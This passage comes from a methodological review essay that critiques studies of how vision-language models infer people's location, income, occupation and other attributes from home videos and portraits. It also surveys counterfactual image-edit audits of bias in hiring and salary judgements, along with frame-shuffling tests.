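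Zhang and colleagues call the number a contribution in some places and "presence" in others. It may be the model's confidence that an object contributed at all, which is what they describe asking for in their methods section, or it may be how often the model named an object when one was in view. On either reading, "92.9%" does not mean that the model based nine tenths of its judgement on a phone. Every figure they quote for an object is above 92%, which leaves little room for the model to rank one object over another.

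### The phone may be bad evidence, correctly reported

The high score the model gave the phone may have faithfully reflected the phone's influence on its answers, and the phone may have been poor evidence of where someone lives. If hiding phones raised accuracy, some answers must have changed, so the phones had influenced the model unless the change was due to chance or an effect of the masking. Zhang and colleagues instead call the phone a "misleading confounder" and treat the gap between its high score and its harmful effect on accuracy as a failure of the model's explanation.

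As evidence of influence, the TV result differs from the other result only in direction. The TV is supposed to be the opposite case, an object that the model both cited and used, but treating the two results as opposites breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using the correct answer to test faithfulness.

Accuracy can even rise without the model naming a different place for any video, because the study calculates accuracy only over the videos for which the model gave an answer. For example, a model might name a place in 50 videos with phones and get 20 right, or 40%. If it then answers "unknown" for nine of the videos it got wrong when the phones are hidden, and repeats its answers for the rest, it has 20 right out of 41, or 49%.

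The phones would still have mattered in that example, because they led the model to guess. Telling this apart from a real correction requires knowing for how many videos the answer changed from a wrong place to the right one, and for how many it changed to "unknown". The study reports neither number for the removal test.

### What a null result for people means

Hiding people did not significantly change accuracy for education, marital status, income or location. Zhang and colleagues infer that for these attributes the model "disregards the user's appearance" and relies almost entirely on the surroundings.

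That does not follow, because accuracy stays the same if equal numbers of answers improve and get worse. Accuracy is an especially weak test for income. On full videos, qwen-vl-max got 18.4% of its income answers right, while random guessing among six options would get 16.7%. Hiding people could have changed every one of its answers and easily left accuracy about the same. A model that is usually wrong about income may still rely heavily on people's clothes, and a test based on accuracy would be unlikely to show it.

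The results for occupation, age and gender are more believable, partly because people appear in so many of the videos. But "person" is a very broad object. The detector's outline of a nurse includes the uniform, and its outline of a builder may include the helmet. The 7.15-point fall for occupation therefore does not show whether the model used a face, a posture or a name badge, which someone deciding what to blur would need to know. All the questions also concern the maker of the video, who may not be the person in view.

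The study also tested adding objects instead of hiding them. Some models received 15 still frames from each video, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing the frames. One way favoured frames that introduced a new kind of object. If a wider range of objects helped the models, they should have done best on these frames.

| Accuracy of qwen-vl-max | Random frames | Evenly spaced frames | Frames with new objects |
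|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40.7% | 42.9% | 44.8% |
| Occupation | 29.9% | 31.9% | 33.5% |
| Gender | 78.5% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Marital status | 56.0% | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| Age | 52.4% | 51.4% | 47.4% |
| Location | 23.9% | 25.7% | 21.7% |
| Income | 13.7% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The object-rich frames did best for education and occupation and worst for age, marital status, location and income. Most of the differences are small. They do not fit the idea that the model infers income mainly from household objects, but they do not refute it, because accuracy is again the only measure. The model may have relied on the extra objects and been misled by them.

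### How much weight the removal results can bear

Ten objects and seven attributes make 70 tests. If hiding objects had no effect, three or four would reach p < .05 by chance, and the TV result is at that level. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about .0007. Of the results in the table, only the effect of people on occupation could pass. The researchers mention a correction for multiple comparisons in their general methods, but don't say whether they applied it across these 70 tests.

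The phone result is harder to explain, because the detector found phones in only 63 videos. If the comparison covered just those, a rise of 8.59 points amounts to five or six videos, too few to reach p < .01 in an ordinary paired test even if no answer had got worse. If the comparison instead covered every video for which qwen-vl-max normally names a place, about 377, the rise means 32 more right answers, all from the 63 videos with phones, which is not believable either. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. They may have pooled several answers per video, or the detector may have found more phones during the removal test.

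The videos are not independent, because 508 of them come from only 58 people, and all of a contributor's videos probably share the same home town and occupation. If one person holds a phone in six videos, and hiding it happens to make the model more likely to choose the right city, the six results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Grouping the videos by contributor would deal with this, but the study does not report such an analysis.

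The researchers did not test hiding several objects together, citing the computation required. They also report that accuracy levelled off once they had hidden more than one object, which seems inconsistent with not having tested this. If objects are hidden only one at a time, a phone and a laptop that support the same guess would each look unimportant.

### The correlations

To compare the two methods overall, Zhang and colleagues correlated the model's figures for objects with the effects of hiding them. They report no measure of how far the two lists of objects overlap, only these correlations:

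| Attribute | Correlation | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | .709 | p < .001 |
| Age | .598 | p < .001 |
| Marital status | .498 | p < .01 |
| Education | .440 | p < .01 |
| Income | .422 | p < .01 |
| Occupation | .346 | p < .05 |
| Location | .171 | not significant |

They conclude that the model's explanations are fairly reliable for gender and age and weak for location and occupation. Judging this conclusion requires knowing what was correlated, but they never say what a single data point is. It could be a video, an object category or an object in a particular video.

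We can guess the number of data points from the significance levels. A correlation of .422 needs at least 37 points to reach p < .01. A correlation of .498 would reach p < .001 with more than 40, but the researchers mark it only as p < .01. If all seven correlations use the same number of points and the usual test, that number is between 37 and 40. This rules out the 508 videos and the ten objects above as the data points. The points could be object categories, since the detector found 75 kinds in total and the rarest may have been left out.

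If each point is a category, a category that appears in a few videos counts as much as "people", which appears in 379. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 38 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.47 for location and from about 0.12 to 0.65 for income, so the model's reports may have been no worse for location than for income. The gap between gender and location is large enough that it is probably real.

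A real gap could still come from the way the study scores influence. The test compares the model's figures with the fall in accuracy, so an object that misleads the model counts as a negative influence. Here is an invented model that guesses locations and reports perfectly which objects change its answers:

| Object | Answers that change when it is hidden | Fall in accuracy (points) | Model's figure |
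|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 40% | 20 | 90% |
| Phone | 40% | −10 | 90% |
| Cup | 5% | 0 | 10% |

The model's figures have a correlation of 1 with the number of answers that change, but only 0.19 with the fall in accuracy, so the accuracy measure penalizes the model for correctly reporting that it used the phone. If objects mislead the model most often about location, location will have the lowest correlation even when the reports are no less faithful. The researchers must have the data to settle this, because counting changed answers requires only the answers they already collected.

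### Stated confidence

The model also gave a percentage for its confidence in each answer. A well-calibrated model that claims 60% confidence is right about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give average confidence for four attributes, which one can set beside the accuracy of qwen-vl-max on full videos:

| Attribute | Average stated confidence | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62% | 79% |
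| Occupation | 61% | 35% |
| Marital status | 46% | 67% |
| Income | 45% | 18% |

The comparison is rough because the researchers do not say which kind of input produced the confidence figures. It suggests that the model's confidence is too low for gender and marital status and far too high for occupation and income. Keeping only the high-confidence answers would discard many correct guesses about marital status and retain many wrong ones about occupation.

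The researchers instead examined whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on sampled frames, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of .626 for gender and .536 for marital status. On full videos, the correlation was near zero for gender (−.036) and negative for education (−.232). For qwen2.5-vl-72b, higher confidence went with more errors about occupation (−.349). An auditor who checked one model's confidence on still frames would therefore learn little about how to interpret its confidence on video.

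### The human judges

The 60 judges had an average age of 23, and most had a bachelor's degree. Each watched ten videos, answered the questions, named the objects behind each answer and gave every object a percentage. They produced 600 sets of answers, six for each of about 100 videos, so the human results cover roughly a fifth of the collection.

Human judges cited a person in 71.6% of their justifications, a TV in 5.1% and a potted plant in 4.4%. They cited books more often when judging education (6.8%) and backpacks more often when judging occupation (6.5%). These justifications are self-reports, like the model's. The researchers didn't hide the cited objects and ask the judges again, so the study cannot show that people describe their own evidence any better than the model does.

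Different judges hardly agreed about the same video. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was .061 for gender and about .001 for the other attributes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Such low agreement on gender is surprising given that the judges were right 67% of the time and most of the videos show people.

The judges also favoured certain answers, which made them less accurate. They chose marketing and sales for 16.1% of occupations, when the true share was 1.8%, and freelancer for 9.8%, when there were no freelancers. They answered "single" for 61.8% of videos and got 47.6% of marital statuses right, while answering "single" every time would have got 51.6% right. Their confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (.092 for occupation and .034 for gender).

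The researchers write that individual judges' accuracy on occupation ranged from 6.67% to 61.11%. The low figure casts doubt on the reporting, because a judge who answers questions about ten videos can get 0%, 10% or 20% right, but not 6.67%.

### Were the models superhuman?

Zhang and colleagues state that the models have "superhuman" abilities and outperform people on every attribute. They compare each human score with the best score of any model under any condition. For occupation, they cite 76.86% for GPT-4o-mini against 29.88% for people. GPT-4o-mini reached that figure by answering "unknown" for 96.5% of the videos, so it named an occupation for only about 18. For marital status, it abstained on as many as 99.57% of the videos, which is all but about two.

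These peak figures do not appear in the study's main results table, where GPT-4o-mini scores 45% on occupation from single frames and abstains 85% of the time. The researchers attribute some of the peaks to "a single best frame". If they picked the best frame after seeing the results, the peaks partly reflect luck.

People almost always answered. They could also say "unknown", but they did so only for location, in 32.7% of cases. The comparison thus sets a model that picks its easiest videos against people who attempted nearly all of theirs. A fairer picture comes from a single model that usually answers, with its score counted both ways. The last column, calculated from the two before it, treats "unknown" as a failure:

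| Attribute | Human judges | qwen-vl-max, full video, when it answered | "Unknown" | qwen-vl-max, right answers out of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.1% | 79.0% | 25.5% | 58.8% |
| Age | 55.7% | 49.9% | 19.0% | 40.4% |
| Education | 38.0% | 35.7% | 29.0% | 25.3% |
| Marital status | 47.6% | 66.6% | 63.3% | 24.4% |
| Income | 22.8% | 18.4% | 26.2% | 13.5% |
| Location | 31.1% | 37.3% | 25.7% | 27.7% |
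| Occupation | 29.9% | 35.1% | 24.5% | 26.5% |

Even on the videos it answered, the model was less accurate than people on age, education and income. Over all videos, it was more accurate than people only on location, where their abstentions lowered their score to about 21%. Some other models did slightly better than people on education, income or occupation by this count, but none did on gender, age or marital status.

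The last column, in turn, is unfair to the model, because the judges got credit for lucky guesses and the model could get none when it refused to answer. This scoring suits some questions better than others. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether models can link scattered documents and photographs to one person, also counts refusals as failures, which makes sense for measuring exposure because a refusal reveals nothing about anyone. To compare ability, the researchers would have to make both the judges and the model answer everything, or score the judges only on the videos that the model had answered.

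This experiment did not establish that the models it tested have a superhuman ability to make such guesses. It also doesn't show that people are better at them than today's models, because the models in the study are old and current ones would very likely do better. Some of the study's tables also need checking. For instance, the comparison of prompts is labelled GPT-4o, but one row repeats all seven of qwen-vl-max's full-video scores to the second decimal place.

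### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. In the closest later test, one model names the clues to where a photograph was taken and other models guess the location. For *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) built a tool to make photographs safe to share. GPT-5 lists the clues that could reveal the location in its own words, such as a city gate with a dark stone arch. Other programs then outline these clues and paint over them.

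On 500 street photographs from 18 European cities, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed 40.2% of locations to within half a kilometre before the edits and 14.6% after them. GPT-5.2 fell from 11.4% to 1.2%. Unlike the phone, which only did harm, the things a model names for location can be very good evidence when it may name anything in view.

Part of the drop may come from general damage to the picture. Replacing a random tenth of the pixels with blurred ones lowered Gemini's success to 28.0%, almost half the drop that the edits caused. The edits altered 19.7% of the pixels on average, and Jin and colleagues did not paint over random regions of the same size for comparison. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-5 can report its own evidence, because GPT-5 did not make the guesses.

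GPT-5's lists were also incomplete. On 100 of the photographs, the researchers let it look again for remaining clues after each round of edits. The share of guesses within one kilometre fell from 29% to 13% after the first round, then to 8% and 5% after the next two. An auditor who stopped at the first list would have missed clues that still gave some locations away.

The largest recent test of judgements about people in videos concerns personality. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 1,104 fifteen-second clips of people talking. The models rated each speaker on five personality traits and separately answered multiple-choice questions about the behaviour behind the ratings, such as when an expression changed or what a hand was doing. The ratings treated as correct were earlier human viewers' impressions, not facts about the speakers.

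When a model got most of a speaker's ratings right, it still failed most of the questions about behaviour 51% of the time on average. For three models from the home-video study, the rate was 88% (GPT-4o-mini), 70% (GPT-4o) and 17% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). It was 11% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading models have evidently become much better at finding the relevant behaviour.

One type of question asks which rating would change most if a certain gesture were absent, but it doesn't test whether a model uses the gesture, because Kang and colleagues did not remove it and ask the model to rate the speaker again. A language model wrote the correct answer from notes on the video, so the model being tested can pass by agreeing with those notes about what ought to matter. Javadov and colleagues did make the changes that they asked models to predict, but only by withholding whole inputs, so they did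 not test the effect of a single object such as the phone on the bedside table.

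## Which visible details change judgements about a person when only one is altered?

A tester can use an image editor to give a person a different jacket, rather than masking the original, and then ask the model the same question about both pictures. Such a controlled edit changes one visible detail and keeps everything else as constant as the editor allows.

### How the comparison works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether glasses affect a model's judgement of a person's wealth. The tester adds glasses to a copy of a portrait and asks the model whether the person in each picture is wealthy or poor. Models' answers can be biased towards the first option or the one labelled (a), so the tester also swaps the order and the labels, and repeats each version of the question several times. If the model answers "wealthy" 6 times out of 12 without glasses and 9 times out of 12 with them, the shift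 is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The tester then repeats this with several hundred other portraits and averages the shifts to estimate the general effect of glasses.

Editing one detail of a portrait has several advantages over hiding objects. The edited picture looks like an ordinary photograph, so the result is less likely to reflect how the model reacts to masks. The tester can also add an object or swap one for another. Each portrait is compared with its own edited version, so differences between people cancel out. Comparing photographs of different people with and without glasses, for example, would partly mean comparing older people with younger ones.

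The main drawback is that we can learn little about any one decision from an average. An average shift of 0.05 could mean that glasses help everybody slightly, or that one person in ten gains 0.5 and the rest gain nothing. To find out what affected the model's judgement that a particular person is poor, a tester has to edit that person's own picture. Image editors also tend to change more than the tester asked for. If the copy with glasses also has a faint smile, the shift reflects the combined effect of the glasses and the smile.

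### Fifty changes to five hundred faces

*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 500 synthetic faces. An image generator made the original portraits, all with a neutral expression, a white background and no accessories. Google's image editor Nano Banana then made about 50 copies of each, with one change per copy, such as acne, a beard, red lipstick or a business suit. This gave about 25,000 images. The researchers inspected 90% of the generated images, and 98% of those passed. To reduce computation, they showed the models only 15,726 images, which covered 34 kinds of change.

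Six open models, all fairly small, answered 25 questions about each image. Each question offered a favourable and an unfavourable word, such as competent or incompetent, honest or fraudulent, home owner or renter, and wealthy or poor. The models answered every question 12 times, with four arrangements of the options and three random seeds. Kolli and colleagues then calculated:

- φ(i, x) = share of valid answers to question i about picture x that choose the favourable word
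- Δ(i) = φ(i, edited picture) − φ(i, original picture)
- signed bias shift = average of Δ over all faces and questions

The signed bias shift runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that the change made the answers more favourable. Here are some of the results, averaged over the six models:

| Change to the portrait | Young faces | Middle-aged faces | Elderly faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn or distressed clothes | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.148 |
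| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Casual clothes | +0.021 | +0.054 | +0.097 |
| Business clothes | +0.085 | +0.127 | +0.162 |
| Full beard (men only) | +0.069 | +0.073 | +0.092 |
| Red lipstick (women only) | +0.071 | +0.070 | +0.059 |
| Thick-rimmed glasses | +0.033 | +0.054 | +0.065 |
| Messy hair | −0.055 | −0.065 | −0.066 |
| Acne | −0.065 | −0.054 | −0.038 |

Clothing had the largest effects, while hair colour, caps and piercings had almost none. About 15 of the 34 changes tested accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift. That is 44% of the changes, so it is not as small a set of cues as Kolli and colleagues suggest. All nine clothing styles tested were among the 15 changes with the largest average shifts.

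This is a problem because the clothing edits also changed the framing. The original portraits show only the head and shoulders, and most edits kept that framing, but the clothing edits produced full-body pictures. Putting someone in casual clothes therefore also revealed their body and made their face smaller. Kolli and colleagues warn about this, but they had no full-body picture in neutral clothes as a baseline.

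Eight of the nine styles, from sportswear to evening dress, raised the scores of elderly faces by 0.065 to 0.091 more than those of young faces. The researchers conclude that age amplifies the effect of clothes, but the framing, which the pictures have in common, may explain the difference. Such different clothes would be unlikely to produce such similar gains, and wrinkles, for instance, are harder to see on a smaller face.

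Comparing two styles of clothing avoids the problem, because both pictures show the full body. People with young faces scored 0.259 higher in business clothes than in worn clothes.

The effects also depended on the question. Averaged over all the changes, the shift was about 0.244 for "stylish or unstylish" and 0.114 for "wealthy or poor", but close to zero for honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness. The shift for style is hardly evidence of bias, because evening dress is more stylish than torn clothes. The shift for wealth is more worrying, because wealth is a sensitive attribute and changing clothes does not change how wealthy a person is, although clothes may be weak evidence of it.

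On average across the models, about 68% of individual edits shifted the score little or not at all, while 18% shifted it by 0.25 or more in either direction. Opposite shifts can also cancel out in an average. Multiple piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011, so the average over everyone is close to zero. An auditor should therefore report the spread of the shifts and the results for each group as well as the average.

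Answers about the original portraits varied with the person's apparent age and body type, and less with ethnicity and gender. These comparisons are between different faces, so they are less controlled than edits to the same portrait.

The models also had no option to answer "unknown". The researchers told them that there was no correct answer, asked them to choose the closer description, and discarded refusals. The results therefore show which way a detail shifts a model's answer when it has to choose. A model that normally declines to guess people's wealth might still decline after any of these edits.

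The judgements of Gemma 4, the newest of the six models, shifted up to 58% less than those of its predecessor, Gemma 3, on questions about personality, but only 42% less on the group of questions that includes wealth, education and style. Newer models may be less sensitive to appearance overall, but judgements in this second group seem to be improving most slowly.

### Edits that get a candidate hired

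In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) searched for whatever edits would make a model prefer a picture, rather than choosing a detail and measuring its effect. Their four tasks were hiring and choosing hotels, houses and products. For the hiring task, they took 100 synthetic pictures of people and had Nano Banana make each candidate more appealing for a job without changing the person's identity.

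They then improved these first edits over up to 30 rounds. In each round, Gemini 3 Flash compared two versions of a picture, picked one and explained what would have made it pick the other. A language model turned the explanation into new editing instructions, and the editor applied them. The researchers tried three search methods of this kind, and the figures below come from their own, which compares two edited versions and revises the one that loses.

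The winning edits replaced casual clothes with suits, blazers and ties, and often added glasses. They also changed plain backgrounds to offices, boardrooms or city skylines, and added desks, tablets and portfolios. Many edits cropped the picture to the waist or shoulders and made the candidate smile and look into the camera.

Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose between pairs of pictures. They saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers set aside choices that changed with the order. In a separate study, 64 people made the same kind of choice. The table gives the probability that a picture wins when its opponent is one of the other two versions:

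| Who chose | Original | First edit | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, all four tasks | 22–33% | 53–57% | 67–73% |
| People, all four tasks | 29% | 59% | 66% |
| People, hiring only | 19% | 69% | 72% |

A version that made no difference would win 50% of the time. The simple first edit produced most of the gain, so a large effect does not require an elaborate search. Cherep and colleagues give exact figures for the models only for the four tasks combined, and show the models' hiring results in charts.

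People reacted about as strongly as the models did, and they reacted most strongly to the hiring edits. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a suit and a desk sway models more than they sway human recruiters. Preferring the candidate in a suit is not obviously a mistake when a photograph is the only information available. It would be more worrying if the edits had the same effect on a model that also had the candidates' CVs, but the experiment did not test this.

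We also can't tell from these results how much the desk contributed, because the search changed many things at once. The researchers did put their list of successful themes into a single instruction and apply it to the original candidates. The resulting pictures did slightly better than those from the search, which shows that the themes work in combination. Measuring the desk's effect would require adding a desk without changing the clothes, the smile or the room.

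The editor may also have changed some of the people. In a check of all 400 pictures in the four tasks, participants had to match each original with its edited version. Both participants assigned to a pair got it wrong for 11 pairs, 10 of which showed job candidates. Two of the original candidates looked alike, which may explain some of the errors, but the editor failed to preserve identity more often for people than for houses or hotels.

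Cherep and colleagues also tested a countermeasure they call image normalization. Before a person or model chooses between two candidates, a model lists their visible differences and an editor tries to remove them. People who saw an original candidate next to an optimised one chose the optimised one 83% of the time. After three rounds of normalization, this fell to 58%, according to the coefficients of the researchers' regression. The models' choices were also more even after three rounds than after one, but they still chose the optimised candidate more often. More of their choices also changed with the order of the pictures, as one would expect when the pictures differ less.

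Normalization helps, but it has drawbacks. It works partly by making the original candidate look more like the optimised one, so both may end up in suits. It would also erase a difference that was relevant to the job, and it relies on the same kind of image editor that sometimes failed to preserve a candidate's identity.

### The same room with a different face

Synthetic portraits allow tight control, but they may not look much like the pictures models see in practice. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from 48 real photographs of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers at work. An image editor produced ten versions of each, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, and left the clothes, pose, background and objects unchanged. In a quality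 check, 97.9% of the pictures showed the intended race and gender.

All ten versions of the doctor's picture show the same white coat and the same background room. If a model assigns the doctor different salaries across these versions, a list of the objects in the picture cannot explain the difference.

In the first task, models saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose who earned more, who was better educated, or whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. On income, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices between pairs of groups were on average 43 percentage points away from an even split, where the maximum is 50. It often picked White men as the higher earners and usually did not pick Black women. When asked whom they would rather approach, the models tended to choose women.

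These figures exaggerate how much the face matters. The two pictures are identical apart from the face, so when a model must choose between them, even a tiny preference can decide every pair. A model that would estimate one person's salary at $81,000 and the other's at $80,000 would pick the first person every time, just as it would if the gap were $50,000. Pairs can show the direction of an effect, but measuring its size requires asking about one picture at a time. The researchers also discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because models refused to answer, so the results describe only the cases in which a model gave a judgement.

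Chen and colleagues therefore added two tasks with one picture each. The models chose higher salary bands for men than for women, with the largest gap in GPT-5, and mostly chose higher bands for White people than for others. Estimates of education were less consistent, as GPT-5 and Llama estimated more education for women and Qwen estimated more for men. A fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, often gave the same answer whatever the picture, so its small differences between groups are uninformative.

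In the last task, which is closest to a real decision, models recommended a salary from a portrait and a short biography. Every face appeared with the same 50 biographies for its occupation, which made 24,000 combinations. The face affected the recommended salary even when everything else was the same. The effects were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for people who were not White. In other occupations the differences were often smaller, and some were in the opposite direction. A single average over all six occupations would hide much of the effect.

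The researchers also compared their results with those from VisBias, an earlier collection of real photographs in which clothes and backgrounds vary from person to person. They measured the gap between Gemini's salary answers for each group and its answers overall. For Black people, this gap was about five times as large in VisBias as in the face-only pictures. Clothes and surroundings may therefore cause much of the gap in ordinary photographs, though the two collections differ in other ways too. For education, the gap for Black people was instead larger in the face-only pictures.

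Even an edit restricted to the face can change more than race and gender. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their editor sometimes altered a person's apparent age or expression, or the hair and collar around the face. They ran several checks for such artefacts and their main findings held, but they present the results as differences under this editing method, not as the pure effect of race or gender.

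### Glasses, bookshelves and video interviews

An edit to a video has to be consistent in every frame, so a low-tech alternative is to film the same person twice. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (Bavarian Broadcasting) tested software from Retorio, a Munich company that scores job applicants' personalities from video. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, they found that wearing glasses could change the assessment and that a bookshelf in the background could make an applicant seem more suitable.

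These results are historical and may not describe current products. A person who records a second take with glasses on will also speak and move a little differently, so a tester needs several takes of each version to measure how much the score varies when nothing is deliberately changed. Adding the bookshelf digitally avoids this problem, because the tester can use the same performance with and without it.

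In *Behind the Screens*, Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025) edited video recordings to test a scoring model, not a VLM or a commercial product. They had trained the model on 15-second clips of people talking to a camera, each with an interview score based on strangers' first impressions. To edit a clip, they converted every frame into a face generator's internal code, shifted that code in a direction associated with gender, ethnicity or age, and generated the frame again.

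Passing a frame through the generator changes it slightly even without an edit. As a control, Mujtaba and Mahapatra therefore also rebuilt the frames with the code unchanged. They then selected the 200 people with the highest interview scores and compared selection rates between groups. They report these as ratios, but the ratios and group sizes allow one to work out how many people each group had among the 200:

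| People edited | Faces only: rebuilt → edited | Faces, scene, sound and words: rebuilt → edited | Number if rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, to look like women | 34 → 140 | 47 → 112 | 83 |
| African Americans, to look Asian or White | 8 → 27 | 11 → 12 | 25 |
| People aged 40 or over, to look younger | 0 → 5 | 9 → 3 | 8 |

The effect for men is very large, but it goes suspiciously far past 83. With faces only, the edited men were more than three times as likely to be selected as the real women. If the edit had changed only gender, the two groups should have done about equally well. The generator probably added something else that raised the score, perhaps a smile or smoother skin. Mujtaba and Mahapatra consider such overshooting normal in a test of sensitivity. The result shows that the scores respond to the edit, but not how much of the response is due to gender.

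The numbers for age are too small to interpret. Using faces only, the model selected five people aged 40 or over after they were made to look younger, an apparent improvement from zero, but it had selected four on the original videos. Rebuilding the frames may therefore matter almost as much as making people look younger. When the model also used the scene, sound and words, making people look younger reduced the number selected from nine to three.

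The edit often failed for African Americans. A separate classifier recognised 92% of them as African American before the edit and 68% afterwards. The figure fell from 85% to 23% for men, and from 85% to 17% for people aged 40 or over. A small change in the number selected could therefore mean that ethnicity has little effect on the model's choices, or just that many of the edited faces looked much the same as before.

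The edits also left the sound and transcript unchanged, so a man given a woman's face kept his own voice. This may be why the effects on men and African Americans were smaller when the model used all its inputs. The surroundings stayed the same too, so the experiment did not test whether an object such as a bookshelf affected the score. A bookshelf could affect it if visible in the first frame, because the full model took its information about the scene from that frame only.

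## What shapes the judgement without being an object?

Two videos of the same bedroom can show the same objects and still lead a model to different judgements about the owner. The videos may differ in how steadily the camera moves, whether the bed is made, or whether a caption names a university. The model may also be biased towards "student" before it receives any frames.

### The order of events

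Shuffling a video's frames destroys the order of events but keeps every object. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and also tested the model on single images:

| Accuracy | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | Single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 72.00% | 61.11% | 70.97% |
| Occupation | 42.86% | 39.06% | 38.28% |
| Location | 31.20% | 27.27% | 31.62% |
| Education | 46.88% | 44.00% | 48.88% |
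| Gender | 89.92% | 88.89% | 85.51% |
| Age | 54.26% | 53.70% | 46.88% |
| Income | 17.65% | 22.73% | 13.02% |

The researchers conclude that order matters most for marital status, because the model observes how people interact over time. But the model did almost as well on single images, which have no order, as on the ordered video. The researchers do not mark the drop from shuffling as statistically significant. In their main results, the same model scores 88.32% for marital status on full videos, and this unexplained 16-point gap is larger than the effect of shuffling.

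The drop may come from very few videos. The study gives no counts, but the smallest that fit these percentages are 18 right out of 25 before shuffling and 11 right out of 18 after. The real counts may be larger. If they are this small, shuffling may not have led the model to name a different marital status for anyone. Accuracy in this study leaves out "unknown" answers, so the model would go from 18 of 25 to 11 of 18 if it switched to "unknown" on seven videos it had previously got right.

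Larger tests suggest that many video models make little use of frame order. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used questions whose answers depend on order, some about events in the video and others about whether the steps of a procedure were in the right order. It then shuffled or reversed the frames and counted how many of a model's correct answers changed. A model that relies on order should change most of them.

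| Correct answers that changed | Events in the video | Steps of a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 20.6% | 0% |
| PLLaVA-13B | 1.2% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve open models scored zero on procedures, possibly because they gave the same reply to every such question. Even a perfect model might not reach 100%, because a procedure that is already in the wrong order is still wrong after shuffling. As a control, Yang and colleagues shuffled videos for questions that do not depend on order. The seven open models in this check changed 4.5% to 9% of those answers, compared with 14% to 28% where order mattered. The effect of order is therefore real but small.

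The effect of order also depends on the question. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at counting events from 21.4% to 11.0%, but barely changed its accuracy on questions about whether an event was visible. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) found no clear benefit from correct order in 38 of 41 comparisons, and warns that accuracy can stay the same when some answers become correct and others become wrong.

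That happened in the test closest to judgements about people. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) shuffled the frames in videos of facial expressions. The scores of two specialised video classifiers fell by 15% to 16%, while those of eight VLMs barely changed. The researchers conclude that VLMs treat a video as an unordered bag of frames. On one set of videos, Qwen2.5-VL got 27.3% right both before and after shuffling. But its precision, the share of videos labelled with an emotion that actually show it, rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Some answers must have changed, so the order of the frames, or at least the position of individual frames, did affect the model.

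### Camera work and two case studies

Zhang and colleagues support their claim about order with two case studies. In the first, the model judged a video's maker to be a single female student aged 18 to 25. It inferred gender from slow, low-angle shots of stone railings and reflections in water, a style it described as more common among women. It inferred age from smooth handheld panning and marital status from the absence of companions or family in the video.

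In the second, it inferred a male engineer from a video that moved through a shopping mall's air-conditioning systems and whose stated purpose was to "deepen professional understanding". It estimated a monthly income of 8,000 to 12,000 RMB because the mall was upmarket but the video showed no luxury purchases.

The researchers write that these cases "confirm" that the model relies on cues that unfold over time. But the only evidence is the model's own rationale, and the same study concludes that such explanations can be unreliable. The prompt may also have influenced the first case. Some of the study's prompts contain a worked example with the same answers (female, 18 to 25, student and not in a relationship), and one version gives a low-angle shot and someone filming alone as part of the reasoning. If the case came from that prompt, the model could have copied both the answers and the reasons.

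Testing the camera work would require changing only the filming, for instance by speeding up the video or adding shake, while keeping the railings and the water. If the model still answered "female", the slow movement was not necessary for that answer.

The study reports higher accuracy for close-ups (43.9%) than for long shots (36.7%), but these were different videos, and a close-up also shows more of a face. Cropping the same video would separate the effect of framing from the effect of what people choose to film.

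### Condition, arrangement and colour

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may use the texture and condition of everyday things, but they did not test this by varying either one. The best evidence that condition matters comes from the edited portraits described earlier, in which the same people scored higher in business clothes than in worn ones. A person detector would return the same result, one person, for both pictures. One could test the arrangement of a bedroom in the same way by comparing a neat bed with the same bed unmade.

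Even colour can be informative. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained image classifiers to predict whether the person in a photograph had the label "female" or "male", which reflected how other people perceived them. For each test they altered all the photographs in the same way and trained a new classifier on them. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random "female" picture above a random "male" one, so 50% is chance. These are the results for COCO, the photograph collection from which Zhang and colleagues took their list of objects:

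| What the classifier received | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Photograph with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6% |
| Photograph with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| Rectangle showing only the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| List of which of 80 kinds of object are present | 75.4% |
| Photograph reduced to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2% |
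| Average red, green and blue only | 58.0% |

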